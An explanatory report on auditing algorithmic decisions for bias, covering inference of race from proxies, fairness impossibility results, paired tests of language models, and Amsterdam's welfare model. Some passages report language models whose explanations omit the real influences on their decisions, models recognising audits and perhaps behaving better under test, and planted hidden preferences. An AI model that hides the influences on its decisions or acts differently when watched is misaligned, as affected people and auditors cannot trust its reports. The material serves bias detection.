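US credit card and car-loan companies have to show that they do not discriminate by race, but they cannot require applicants to state their race. Regulators have instead inferred it using Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG), which estimates the probability that a person belongs to each racial group. It combines census figures on how common the person's surname is in each group with figures on who lives in their area. *Fairness Under Unawareness* (Chen, Kallus and colleagues, 2018) reports that this method supported a $98 million fine against a car-loan company, and that later work found it tended to overstate gaps between groups.

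They show why with the example of a town with two neighbourhoods. The rich one has 70 people from group A and 30 from group B, and the poor one has 30 from A and 70 from B. A lender approves everyone in the rich neighbourhood and nobody in the poor one, so the true approval rates are 70% for A and 30% for B, a gap of 40 points. An analyst who knows only addresses assigns everyone to the majority group of their neighbourhood and reports rates of 100% and 0%, a gap of 100 points. The reported gap is too large because the analyst counted the 30 approved people from group B as A and the 30 rejected people from group A as B.

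Chen and colleagues propose counting each person fractionally instead, so someone in the rich neighbourhood counts as 0.7 of a person from A and 0.3 of a person from B. This method gives the right answer here, but only because the lender treats neighbours alike. The next table adds two lenders that do not. Lender 2 comes from the same paper, and lender 3 reverses lender 2's preference.

| Lender | True gap | Gap if each person goes in the likelier group | Gap if each person counts fractionally |
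|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Approves by neighbourhood only | 40 points | 100 points | 40 points |
| 2. Within each neighbourhood, approves B 10 points more often | 10 points | 46 points | 18 points |
| 3. Within each neighbourhood, approves A 10 points more often | 30 points | 54 points | 22 points |

A regulator most wants to catch Lender 3, because it treats neighbours differently by race, but the fractional method understates that lender's gap. Chen and colleagues found that the method generally understated the gap on real mortgage data too.

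*Assessing Algorithmic Fairness with Unobserved Protected Class Using Data Combination* (2019) proves that proxy information alone generally cannot determine the exact gap, whatever formula is used. For lender 3, the analyst can see that it approved 77 of 100 people in the rich neighbourhood and 23 of 100 in the poor one. If group A received as many of those approvals as possible, the gap would be 86 points in its favour. If group B did, the gap would be 6 points in group B's favour. The records are consistent with any gap between these two. An organisation that has to infer group membership should report a range like this, or check the inference on a sample of people who stated their group.

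A third party can hold the sensitive data instead. The organisation sends it decisions under code numbers, and the third party matches them to people's groups and returns only the totals. In a similar arrangement for the pymetrics study, the company gave a university its scores and demographic answers without names, under a contract that forbade attempts to identify anyone and required deletion at the end. The company had 30 days to review a publication and could remove confidential information, but it couldn't veto the findings. This kind of arrangement protects privacy and makes an unwelcome result harder to suppress. It can't supply answers that people never gave, and matching errors can obscure a real gap. Very small groups also need care, because the selection rate of a group with one member reveals what happened to that person.

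### Why the error rates cannot all match

Selection rates don't measure whether the decisions were right. When reliable outcome data exist, an organisation can also compare errors between groups, although this comparison has a limit that engineering cannot remove.

The limit came to light in the dispute over COMPAS, a tool courts use to assess defendants' risk of reoffending. ProPublica reported that false alarms were more common among Black defendants. Northpointe, the tool's developer, replied that a high-risk rating was equally reliable for both groups, since about the same share of high-risk Black and white defendants went on to reoffend. Both were right about the numbers, and *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) explained how that was possible.

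Three quantities matter when a tool flags people as likely to reoffend. The predictive value is the share of flagged people who do reoffend. The miss rate is the share of reoffenders the tool does not flag, and the false positive rate is the share of non-reoffenders it flags. For example, a tool might have a predictive value of 0.6 and a miss rate of 0.4 in each of two groups of 1,000 people, with base rates of reoffending of 30% and 15%.

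| | Base rate 30% | Base rate 15% |
|---|---|---|
| Reoffend | 300 | 150 |
| Reoffend and have a flag (60% of them) | 180 | 90 |
| All flags, if 60% are correct | 300 | 150 |
| False alarms | 120 | 60 |
| Do not reoffend | 700 | 850 |
| False positive rate | 120/700 = 17% | 60/850 = 7% |

The tool performs equally for both groups on the two measures it was built to equalise, yet a person who does not reoffend is more than twice as likely to be flagged in the first group as in the second. The first group has more reoffenders, so it has more correct flags. For the same proportion of flags to be correct in both groups, the first must also have more false alarms, and these fall on a smaller number of people who do not reoffend.

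The same steps in symbols give Chouldechova's identity. With base rate p, predictive value PPV, miss rate FNR and false positive rate FPR, the correct flags are p(1 − FNR) of the group. There are (1 − PPV)/PPV false alarms for each correct flag, and they fall on the 1 − p who do not reoffend. Therefore

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

If a tool's positive predictive value (PPV) and false negative rate (FNR) are the same in two groups but the prevalence of the outcome (p) differs, its false positive rate (FPR) must also differ, unless the tool makes no false positives or correctly flags nobody. Prevalence differed in the COMPAS data, which cover 6,150 Black and white defendants in Broward County, Florida. In those data, 51% of the Black defendants and 39% of the white defendants were officially recorded as reoffending within two years.

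These measures cannot all be equal across the groups, and Chouldechova sets out the options. Keeping the predictive value equal while equalising false positives can make the tool miss many more reoffenders. In the example, bringing the first group's false positive rate down to 7% would mean missing 75% of that group's reoffenders instead of 40%. For COMPAS, she calculates that the miss rate for Black defendants would have to rise to about 70%. The alternative, which she thinks preferable in at least some cases, is to equalise both kinds of error and let the predictive value differ. If both invented groups had a miss rate of 40% and a false positive rate of 12%, a flag would be correct 68% of the time in the first group and 47% in the second. A judge who knew this would have reason to take the flag less seriously for the second group.

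Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved that a similar result holds for scores as well as yes-or-no flags. They set three conditions. Scores must be calibrated in each group, so that 20% of the people with a score of 20% reoffend. The average score of people who reoffend must be the same in both groups, and so must the average score of people who don't. Call these two averages x and y. Calibration makes a group's overall average score equal to its base rate, so base rates of 30% and 15% give 0.30x + 0.70y = 0.30 and 0.15x + 0.85y = 0.15. The only solution is x = 1 and y = 0, which is perfect prediction. Kleinberg and colleagues show that all three conditions can hold only if prediction is perfect or the base rates are equal, and that coming close to all three requires coming close to one of those cases.

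These theorems don't excuse every gap, though organisations sometimes treat them as if they do. They rule out exact equality, but organisations can often choose how large the gap is. In the invented example, if the tool could achieve predictive values of 0.65 and 0.55 instead of 0.6 in both groups, the false positive rates would be 14% and 9%, and the difference between them would halve. Chouldechova likewise finds that small departures from equal predictive value leave considerable room to adjust the errors in COMPAS.

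The base rates may also be wrong, because courts observe arrests, not offences. Chouldechova cites FBI figures in which the police cleared 46% of violent crimes and 19.4% of property crimes. Suppose both invented groups reoffend at the same rate, but the police catch people from the first group twice as often. The records would still show 30% and 15%. A tool could then look equally reliable for both groups only because its predictions reflected the difference in policing.

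### Choosing a measure

The measures can conflict, so an organisation has to choose which one matters most, and it should base that choice on how decisions made with the system affect people.

When a flag leads to a penalty, false positives matter most because they punish people who did not deserve it. Chouldechova shows this with a simple sentencing rule that gives the maximum sentence to everyone with a flag and the minimum to everyone else. If sentences range from 0 to 12 months and two groups have false positive rates of 17% and 7%, people who would not have reoffended serve on average 1.2 months longer in the first group. If a flag brings help instead, the worst harm is to people who need help but are not flagged, so the hospital that wanted to give extra nurse visits to patients at risk was right to compare how often each group was missed.

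Calibration matters most when a person reads the score and then decides. If a score of 40% corresponds to a different actual risk in each group, the reader either makes mistakes or starts adjusting for race, and Kleinberg and colleagues point out that the reader has a clear incentive to adjust. A hospital or court may well need one measure for the score and another for the action that follows.

All the error measures depend on a sound label, which the health algorithm lacked. When the only outcome on file is the organisation's own past decision, a low error rate means that the system closely reproduces those decisions, and selection rates are the better guide. Selection rates also suit decisions about jobs and university places, which people generally want. Chouldechova thinks equal selection rates may be desirable or legally necessary in those settings, but finds them hard to justify as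 a goal when predicting who will reoffend. A low impact ratio is only a reason to investigate, because a job-related difference between the applicants may explain it.

Before anyone sees the results, the organisation should write down which measure it will use and how large a gap between groups would lead it to act. With several groups and four or five measures, somebody can nearly always find a result that looks good afterwards. The call-centre firm would start with the impact ratio for each job. It can add error rates for the people it hired regardless of their CVs, because it knows which of them stayed.

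## Testing language models for influences they do not mention

A language model's explanation of a decision may leave out things that affected it. The model generates the explanation word by word, like any other text, and nothing in that process makes it list every influence. Checking for bias by reading the explanation can therefore miss some influences.

Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, gave Claude Sonnet 4 two copies of a loan application from a 55-year-old janitor with an annual income of $156,564. One copy described him as Caucasian and the other as African American. The model rejected the first, writing that the income was exceptionally high for a janitor and might point to fraud. It approved the second and called the same income strong. The reasoning quoted in the paper never mentions ethnicity, and each explanation looks sensible on its own.

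Researchers have tested whether models disclose what influenced their answers by planting a hint in a question and checking whether a model that follows the hint mentions it. *Lie to Me* (2026) cites earlier results in which Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint only 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. Explanations that omitted the hint were longer than those that mentioned it, so more detail doesn't make an explanation more trustworthy. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) reports similar omissions without planted hints. Checking a model's reasoning for prejudice is also an unreliable way to detect bias in its answers. *Do Biased Models Have Biased Thoughts?* (Rajwal, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared bias in five models' reasoning with bias in their answers and found that the correlation was mostly below 0.6.

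### Counting flips

A paired test examines a model's decisions without relying on its explanations. The tester makes two versions of an input that differ in one feature, sends both to the model and compares the results. The test doesn't require access to the model's internals, so a deployer can run it on a product bought from a supplier.

Suppose the call-centre firm now has a language model read each CV and decide whether to invite the applicant. The firm takes 1,000 CVs and makes two versions of each, one with a man's name and one with a woman's.

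| | Woman's version invited | Woman's version rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Man's version invited | 470 | 60 |
| Man's version rejected | 30 | 440 |

The model invites 53% of the men's versions and 50% of the women's, an effect of 3 percentage points. The 910 pairs with the same decision on both versions don't show which sex the model favours, so only the 90 flips matter. If the name made no difference, each flip would be as likely to go one way as the other, like a coin toss. McNemar's test measures how far the split is from even, where b and c are the numbers of flips in each direction:

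χ² = (b − c)² / (b + c) = (60 − 30)² / (60 + 30) = 10

Chance would produce a value of 10 or more with a probability of about 0.0016.

Pairing makes the test much more sensitive because the two versions in each pair share a CV, so differences between people's CVs can't obscure the effect of the name. If the model had instead invited 53% of 1,000 men and 50% of 1,000 different women, the two-proportion z-test would give only 1.3, well short of 1.96.

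A single flip doesn't prove that the changed detail influenced the decision, because many models choose their words partly at random and can give the same CV a yes on one run and a no on the next. This randomness adds flips in both directions about equally, so the test measures the difference between them. A flip rate on its own is also hard to interpret. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) cites audits of emergency triage in which changing the patient's sex flipped between 9.9% and 43.8% of decisions. Those figures don't show which sex was treated worse, or how many decisions would have flipped if the researchers had sent the same case twice.

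The firm will probably want to test features other than names. The Bonferroni correction divides the usual threshold of 0.05 by the number of features tested, which keeps the chance of any false alarm to 5% or less. The result for names is significant if the firm tests 20 features, where the threshold is 0.0025, but not if it tests 50, where the threshold is 0.001. A firm worried about a specific feature should therefore test it separately, and decide to do so before seeing any results.

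### Searching for features nobody suspected

An ordinary paired test depends on someone thinking of which feature to test. Arcuschin and colleagues automated this to find unverbalized biases, which are biases that a model's reasoning doesn't mention. Their procedure has six steps.

1. Software sorts the inputs into ten clusters of similar cases and picks three from each.
2. A language model reads those 30 cases and proposes features that might sway a biased reader. It doesn't see any of the tested model's answers. For each feature, it also writes instructions for adding it to a text and for removing it.
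3. The tested model decides the original cases. If it cites a feature as a reason in more than 30% of its explanations, the software drops that feature.
4. A second language model rewrites each case into a version with the feature and a version without it. A third checks whether anything else changed, and this check removed 42% of the proposed features.
5. The tested model decides both versions, starting with up to 20 cases per cluster and doubling the number at each stage. After each stage, the software applies McNemar's test with the Bonferroni correction.
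6. The software checks the explanations again, this time only for the pairs that flipped, and drops any feature cited in more than 30% of them.

Testing after every stage saves money, but each extra test raises the chance of a false alarm. The procedure therefore requires much stronger evidence early on. With 20 features, the significance threshold is about 0.00002 after half the cases and relaxes to 0.0025 only at the end. The software also stops testing a feature once it has recorded at least 25 flips and the probability of reaching significance is below 1%. Together these rules cut the number of requests by about a third.

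### What the models favoured

Arcuschin and colleagues tested seven models from 2025. Three came from Google (Gemini 2.5 Flash and the 12B and 27B sizes of Gemma 3), and the others were Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's GPT-4.1, Alibaba's QwQ-32B and xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast. The models screened 1,336 CVs for a software job, 2,500 synthetic loan applications and 1,500 synthetic university applications.

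| Task | What the models favoured | Models affected | Size of the shift (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hiring | Women | 5 | 2.8–5.1 |
| Hiring | Black applicants | 5 | 2.7–5.1 |
| Hiring | Spanish language skills | 1 | 4.0 |
| Loans | Women | 5 | 1.5–2.8 |
| Loans | Ethnic minorities | 2 | 2.0–6.0 |
| Loans | Minority religions | 1 | 3.7 |
| Loans | Flawless English | 3 | 2.1–4.8 |
| Loans | Formal writing | 2 | 3.3–4.4 |
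| Admissions | Women | 3 | 2.6–6.0 |
| Admissions | Ethnic minorities | 4 | 2.6–5.8 |

Every unverbalized effect of sex favoured women, and every effect of race or ethnicity favoured the minority group.

The religion result came from adding one sentence about religious affiliation to otherwise identical loan applications. Claude Sonnet 4 approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often. In one pair, it treated the same debt-to-income ratio as an insurmountable problem in the application it rejected and a minor one in the application it approved. It cited religion in only 12.4% of the responses where the decision flipped. The p-value implies that roughly 220 of the 2,500 pairs flipped in favour of the minority religion and 130 flipped the other way.

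The results on language and tone were unexpected, and a standard audit by race and sex would not have tested for them. Both Gemma models approved more loans when the application was in formal English. Both also approved fewer when it contained grammatical errors, as did Gemini 2.5 Flash. QwQ-32B invited candidates more often when their CVs mentioned Spanish, although the job didn't require it. A follow-up test suggested that this was partly an ethnic or cultural preference and not just a reward for knowing another language. None of these effects appeared consistently across the three tasks.

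Arcuschin and colleagues use "bias" only descriptively and leave the moral judgement to the user. Preferring flawless English may be reasonable when hiring an editor, but it is much harder to defend when assessing loan applications, because the applications were otherwise the same and the preference penalises people who learned English late.

Deployers need to be careful with the citation check, because a clean result can mean either that a feature had no significant effect or that the model mentioned it. Of 30 features that shifted the other six models' decisions without being cited, the procedure cleared Grok 4.1 Fast of 27, 17 because the effect wasn't significant and ten because the model had mentioned the feature. Even calling a feature irrelevant counts as citing it. If the call-centre firm's model openly wrote that a two-year gap in a CV was a concern, the procedure would drop employment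 gaps from the search, even though they count against women. The check makes sense for someone who relies on the written reasoning to catch problems. An organisation that wants to know whether people get equal treatment should switch it off and look at every effect.

### How far to trust the results

To test the procedure, Arcuschin and colleagues told Gemma 3 27B to secretly favour certain applicants. The procedure detected 85% of these planted biases. But they had told the model always to approve one kind of applicant and always to reject the other, so this result is weak evidence of how well the procedure detects a shift of 2 or 3 points. When they repeated the loan search five times on the smaller Gemma model, the procedure found a gender effect every time, the effects of English and formality four times, and an ethnicity effect only twice.

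Because the strict tests suppress borderline results, the number of biases found is a lower bound. The paper treats its effect sizes as lower bounds too, but for biases that pass the tests they are more likely to be too high, since a weak effect often passes only when chance has exaggerated it.

In another check, they rewrote the CVs three times for each of nine features and tested Gemma 3 12B on them. Changing race shifted acceptances by an average of 2.2 points, but adding a willingness to relocate shifted them by 2.8 and adding Microsoft Office skills by 1.8. In all nine cases the version with the feature did better, so the rewriting itself may improve a CV slightly. That can't explain the main results on sex, because women did better whether the software treated "female" or "male" as the feature to add. But a tester should include some neutral edits, such as a change of hobby, to measure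 how much rewriting alone changes the decision.

### Why other studies point the other way

Two well-known studies from 2024 found that models favoured White people. Wilson and Caliskan (2024), in *Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval*, found a preference for White names in 85.1% of their tests and for Black names in 8.6%. They used three embedding models rather than asking a chatbot for a decision. Embedding models turn a text into a list of numbers so that software can measure how closely a CV resembles a job description. For each job, they took the closest 10% of CVs and checked whether each group had its fair share. The 85.1% is therefore the share of tests that favoured White names and doesn't show how large the preference was.

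The result also depended on how common the names were. Wilson and Caliskan first used White names that appear about 5.5 times as often in text as the Black ones, to reflect the US population. With equally common names, the models favoured Black names in 51.9% of tests and White names in 22.2%. This second test is better evidence about race itself, although the first is closer to what real applicants would face. Employers should care about both, because marking down rare names hurts Black applicants even if race is not the cause.

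Newer chat models behave differently. In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) sent 24,024 pairs of applications with White and Black names to each of 14 models and asked for a one-word answer. GPT-3.5, the only model from 2023, favoured the White name in 953 pairs and the Black name in 443, a gap of 2.12 percentage points. Of the 13 later models, nine favoured Black names, by up to 3.01 points, and four showed no clear difference. Most of the later models also favoured women, but GPT-5.4-mini, from March 2026, showed no significant gap by race or sex. Gao and colleagues suggest that developers' later tuning first reversed the old pattern and then moved towards neutrality. The data fit this explanation, but GPT-3.5 is the only model tested that showed the old pattern.

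Recent models do not always favour women. In *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) had five models estimate salaries for 2,484 CVs. All five gave the men's versions higher estimates, by 1% to 2.8%. The versions differed in wording as well as name, so a man might be a "technical lead" and a woman with the same work history a "people manager". When the researchers kept the descriptions the same and changed only names, titles and pronouns, three of four models still gave men higher estimates if told to act as an ordinary recruiter, but only one did if told to act as a senior expert. A deployer therefore has to test the output it uses, with its own prompt.

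### Dialect instead of names

*AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect* (Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues, 2024) tested language models by varying the dialect of a text without mentioning the writer's race. The researchers took tweets in African American English and, in one of two settings, paired them with translations into standard American English. They put each tweet into a sentence such as "A person who says … tends to be" and measured which next words the model gave a high probability. All the models matched speakers of African American English to less prestigious jobs.

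The preprint *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality* (2024) tested language models in imaginary trials where a tweet was the only evidence. The models convicted 68.7% of defendants who used African American English and 62.1% of those who used standard English. Yet when the researchers asked explicitly about African Americans, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 produced only positive adjectives. Training on human feedback had improved what models said about the group but had no clear effect on how they judged the dialect. A model could therefore pass a test that swaps applicants' names and still penalise some applicants for the way they write.

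Hofmann and colleagues tested models that are now old, but Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026), in *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, found the same problem in Llama 3.1 8B, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o-mini. The gap grew when a model rated the two tweets against each other instead of one at a time. A test that sends one CV at a time could therefore understate the bias of a model that an employer uses to rank applicants.

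Side-by-side comparison seems to matter less in tests that use names. Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, sent 40,726 requests about hiring, lending and medical triage to five models, and none of their 36 planned comparisons was significant after correction. Models shown two applications that differed only in a name treated them as equal, just as they did when the difference was a hobby. Tweets in two dialects, by contrast, aren't identical in content, so preferring one can appear justified. Vohra and Ravikiran also found that being listed first helped a candidate as much as any demographic effect they measured, so anyone testing a ranking has to run each pair in both orders.

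The models Vohra and Ravikiran tested nearly always recognised an obvious audit, and models may behave better when they can tell they are being tested. Vohra and Ravikiran planted artificial disparities to confirm that their method could detect them, but this doesn't show how the models would treat real applicants. A deployer can reduce the risk by sending the two versions of a test case separately, mixed in with ordinary cases.

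The choice of test cases also matters. Guey, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing demographic bias in AI-based emergency police dispatch*, tested 11 leading models on emergency calls. The caller's description of people's religion, sex or race affected the priority the models gave a call when it was unclear how serious the incident was, but had little effect when it was obvious. Gender effects were much larger in Mandarin, and race effects were stronger in English. The firm should therefore include many borderline CVs, in every language its applicants use. But if it tests only borderline CVs, it will overestimate how many applicants the bias affects.

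### What a paired test can miss

The two versions may differ in ways the tester did not intend. In a formality example from Arcuschin and colleagues, the casual applicant wanted a loan to relax on a nice holiday, while the formal one wanted a holiday so that "my family and me" could recharge. The formal version had therefore also added a family. Automatic rewriting can also produce unlikely people, such as a Hindu applicant called Miguel Garcia, and a model's reaction to an odd combination may reveal little about how it treats ordinary applicants. Someone should read a sample of the pairs, particularly those where the model's decision changed.

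A test can't find a feature that nobody proposed. In the automated search, one language model read only 30 cases, so it could easily miss a feature that is rare or peculiar to one employer. The firm can add features to the list, and people who know the work are likely to suggest better ones than the software.

Detecting small effects takes many cases. Arcuschin and colleagues calculate that with 1,600 pairs, 20% of which flip, and a threshold of 0.001, a test has an 80% chance of detecting an effect of about 4.6 points. With 800 pairs, the effect has to be 6.5 points for the same chance of detection.

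Finally, swapping names measures only the effect of the name. Both versions of a CV contain the same employment gap, so a model that penalises gaps could pass the test and still invite fewer women if more of them have gaps. Wilson and Caliskan note that women's CVs more often contain words such as "cared" and men's words such as "repaired". The firm would have to test those features separately, and it would still need the selection rates of its real applicants to measure their combined effect.

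### Comparing a model with its base

Many deployers use a model that a provider has fine-tuned from a published one, known as the base model. A deployer that can get the base model can run the same pairs through both. A gap of 1 point in the base model and 4 points in the fine-tuned one would suggest that fine-tuning added most of the gap.

This still requires the tester to have a feature to test. In *Distill to Detect*, Talaei, Chinta and colleagues (2026) address the harder case in which a model has picked up a preference that shows only when a particular subject comes up, and the tester doesn't know which subject. They trained copies of a small Llama model on material about other subjects to make them prefer either owls or the soft drink Fanta. As with other hidden signals in training data, reading that material would not have revealed the preference.

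Even on unrelated questions, such a model gives slightly different probabilities to each possible next word than its base model does, and the method uses those differences. The tester freezes the base model and attaches a small add-on called a cartridge, which works like a learned prompt in front of every input. Training the cartridge on 5,000 ordinary instructions brings the base model's probabilities as close as possible to the suspect model's. The cartridge is too small to copy every difference, so it captures mainly the strongest and most consistent one, which in these experiments was the planted preference. The base model with the cartridge then starts to show that preference in its answers, where an automated auditor can notice it.

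The table gives the share of sessions in which the auditing program Petri identified the preference.

| Planted preference | Suspect model | Base with cartridge | Base with LoRA add-on | Fully retrained base |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Owls | 37% | 70% | 10% | 17% |
| Fanta | 33% | 100% | 47% | 47% |

The larger copies learned the preference too, but they also had enough capacity to learn the suspect model's tendency not to show it on other subjects. Of the five cartridge sizes tested, from 4 to 64 tokens, 16 worked best. On a second model family, Qwen3, detection rose from 12% to 40% for owls and from 8% to 47% for Fanta, so the method would still have missed the preference in more than half of the sessions.

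The tester needs access to the base model and to the suspect model's word probabilities, but many commercial services return only text. The experiments also favoured the method, because the researchers planted the preferences by having a model imitate one that had a prompt, and a cartridge acts much like a prompt. Talaei and colleagues expect demographic stereotypes to be harder to concentrate in this way than a preference for one brand, and leave such stereotypes to future work. The comparison also cannot reveal a bias that the base model already had, because both models would share it. The deployer still has to propose a feature and count the flips to find such a bias.

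## Correcting a harmful pattern

The right remedy for a harmful pattern depends on its cause. For example, if the pattern comes from a faulty label, hiring staff to review the model's output creates a daily expense without correcting the label.

| Remedy | Cause it suits | Access it needs | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change the label | The label is a poor stand-in for the goal | Training data that include a better outcome | Choosing and recording that outcome |
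| Collect missing cases | The sample leaves people out | The people left out | Time, and some decisions that turn out badly |
| Remove a variable | One column carries most of the pattern | Training data | Lost information |
| Reweight the data | Past decisions favoured one group without good reason | Training data that include each person's group | Usually some accuracy |
| Constrain training | The same, or a pattern that experts know to be wrong | Training code and data | Usually some accuracy |
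| Edit the model | A visible pattern that is wrong for the intended use | The model's internals | Experts' time |
| Change the threshold | The scores are sound but the cut-off is not | Scores | More or fewer cases to handle |
| Add human review | Errors that a person can recognise in a single case | Outputs | Staff time |
| Stop using the system | Nothing else works well enough | None | A return to the old process and its faults |

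A deployer that buys its model can usually change the threshold, add reviewers or stop using the system. It needs the provider's help for anything else.

### Labels, missing cases and deleted columns

Changing the label was the right remedy for the health algorithm that predicted cost instead of illness, and doing so doesn't always require new data. *The Legal Duty to Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (Black, Koepke and colleagues, 2024) describes models built on US tax records that had less unequal effects once they predicted how much money an audit would recover instead of whether there was fraud. But a new label can also have faults. If the call-centre firm replaced "hired" with a manager's rating, the model would copy the manager's opinions instead of the recruiter's.

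Collecting missing cases is harder when the organisation's own decisions caused the gap in the data. The firm can only learn how rejected applicants would have performed by hiring some of them, as it did with its batch of 400. The firm can tolerate a few poor hires, but a hospital can't send patients home at random to complete its records.

Deleting the column that records a sensitive attribute is easy, but the results vary widely. Kamiran and Calders (2011), in *Data preprocessing techniques for classification without discrimination*, trained decision trees on four datasets with and without that column. On Dutch census data, deleting sex reduced the gap between men and women in predicted high-level jobs from 34.9 to 17.9 percentage points. Deletion hardly helped on the other three datasets, and on one of them, US income data, the gap rose slightly, from 16.5 to 16.7 points.

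Deleting a column helps when it accounts for most of the pattern and the remaining columns can't replace it. The employment gap in the call-centre file is such a column, because without it the model invites half of the men and half of the women.

Removing the sex column makes matters worse when the model needs it to interpret another column. Suppose the firm's typing test still uses the keyboard that takes 10 words a minute off women's speeds, but the label is now a sound measure of how well people handle calls. A model given each applicant's sex can learn that a woman recorded at 40 words a minute does as well as a man recorded at 50. Without that column, it has to score her like a man recorded at 40. Using sex in the decision may be unlawful, so the firm should replace the keyboard. It should also keep a record of sex outside the model so that it can compare selection rates for men and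 women.

### Reweighting the records

Reweighting leaves every record as it is and makes some count for more during training. Kamiran and Calders give a record with group s and label y the weight

w(s,y) = P(s)P(y) / P(s,y)

The numerator is the share of records that would have this combination if group and outcome were unrelated, and the denominator is the share that actually has it. Suppose an employer hired 30 of 60 men and 10 of 40 women.

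| | Records | Expected share | Actual share | Weight | Weighted records |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men hired | 30 | 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24 | 0.30 | 0.8 | 24 |
| Men rejected | 30 | 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36 | 0.30 | 1.2 | 36 |
| Women hired | 10 | 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16 | 0.10 | 1.6 | 16 |
| Women rejected | 30 | 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24 | 0.30 | 0.8 | 24 |

In the weighted data, the employer has hired 24 of 60 men and 16 of 40 women, or 40% of each. The fitting procedure multiplies each record's error by its weight, so a mistake about a hired woman now counts twice as much as the same mistake about a hired man.

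Kamiran and Calders also tried changing labels. A preliminary model ranks the candidates, and the developer relabels the highest-ranked rejected women as hired and the lowest-ranked hired men as rejected. In this example, six changes in each direction are enough. A third method duplicates some records and drops others. On the US income data, a version that focused on borderline cases cut a decision tree's gap between men and women from 16.5 to 3.3 percentage points, while accuracy fell from 86.1% to 84.3%.

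All three methods assume that the groups should have the same rate of success. Kamiran and Calders concede that this is often too strict, because a legitimate factor may explain part of the difference. They give the example of a car insurer that turns away more men because more men have had several accidents.

Balanced training data also don't guarantee balanced decisions. Suppose that in the call-centre firm's original file, recruiters treated men and women alike if they had the same typing result and kind of CV. They still hired 37% of men and 32% of women, because more women had gaps in their CVs. Reweighting by sex brings both figures to 34.5%. But the score for applicants who passed the typing test and had a gap rises only from 20% to 21%, far below the 50% cut-off. The firm therefore invites the same people as before, 45% of the men and 35% of the women.

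The weights can have no effect on a large neural network. A network that fits every training example almost perfectly has almost no error left, so multiplying that error by a weight such as 1.6 changes little. *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?* (2021) shows that this can happen with the usual error measure, and that a different measure can restore the weights' effect. The survey *Fairness in Machine Learning* (2020) reports that reweighting can preserve more accuracy than relabelling or deleting columns, but may make a model less stable.

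### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam used reweighting on Smart Check, a model it began designing in 2019 to choose which welfare applications to investigate. Caseworkers had been making that choice. Investigators can demand bank statements, summon applicants and visit their homes, and in more than half of cases they found nothing wrong. The city wanted to investigate fewer people and find more errors. It gave its code and documents to the investigative newsroom Lighthouse Reports and ran the journalists' tests on data it could not legally share.

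Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* describes the model as an explainable boosting machine, which is readable, like the newer pneumonia model. It had 15 inputs, including applicants' assets, their past benefits and the number of addresses on file. The city left out sex, nationality and age, and tried to avoid proxies such as postcodes. The model flagged any application that scored above 0.56.

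The city trained the model on about 3,400 past investigations. More than half of these had the label "investigation-worthy", although caseworkers normally flagged only about 7% of people. The city admitted that the label was open to interpretation.

The city chose to measure fairness by the share of all people in each group whom the model wrongly flagged. Lighthouse Reports calculated this and three other measures for the first version of the model.

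| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of the whole group (the city's measure) | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those who did not warrant investigation | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |

A model can meet the city's standard and still be more likely to flag non-Dutch applicants than Dutch ones when neither warrant investigation. These figures imply that 47% of the Dutch applications and 60% of the non-Dutch ones warranted investigation. If the model had wrongly flagged 14% of all applicants in each group, it would have met the standard. But among applicants who did not warrant investigation, it would have flagged 26% of the Dutch and 35% of the non-Dutch.

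The city tested the first version on applications from April 2021 to March 2022, and staff reinvestigated the flagged ones without consequences for the applicants. People without Dutch citizenship were 30% more likely to be wrongly flagged than Dutch citizens, and people with a non-Western nationality almost twice as likely as those with a Western one. Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) adds that men were 14% more likely to be wrongly flagged than women. The city also tested its caseworkers, which few organisations do, and found that they more often wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals.

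The developers then reweighted the training data by nationality. They gave less weight to non-Western applicants whom investigators had found worth investigating and more to Western ones, and did the reverse for applicants found not worth investigating. The gap in wrongful flags between the two groups almost disappeared. But the gap between parents and other applicants grew, as did the gap in how often a flag was correct.

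In mid-2023 the city ran nearly 1,600 live applications through the reweighted model. Women were now 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch applicants more likely than non-Dutch ones. The model also increased the number of investigations and was hardly better than caseworkers at finding applications that warranted investigation. According to Lighthouse Reports, the model had fully replaced the caseworkers' screening, so the city couldn't compare the model's biases with theirs on the same applications. In Pulitzer Center's account, however, a person also reviewed each application.

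In late November 2023, Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official responsible for social affairs, ended the pilot. He said later that he would have found it very difficult to justify an algorithm with so much bias. The city put the cost at about €500,000, plus €35,000 for the consultancy Deloitte.

### Why the correction did not last

Lighthouse Reports thinks the cut-off was too low because the model was trained on data in which most cases warranted investigation. A higher cut-off would have reduced the number of flags. This would explain why the model flagged too many cases, but not why its bias changed direction.

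A change in the population might explain the pilot's results. The weights balanced data on people caseworkers had already flagged as suspicious, but the pilot covered everyone who applied. *Chasing Fairness Under Distribution Shift* (2023) treats this as a general problem, since a model that is fair on one dataset may not be fair on another.

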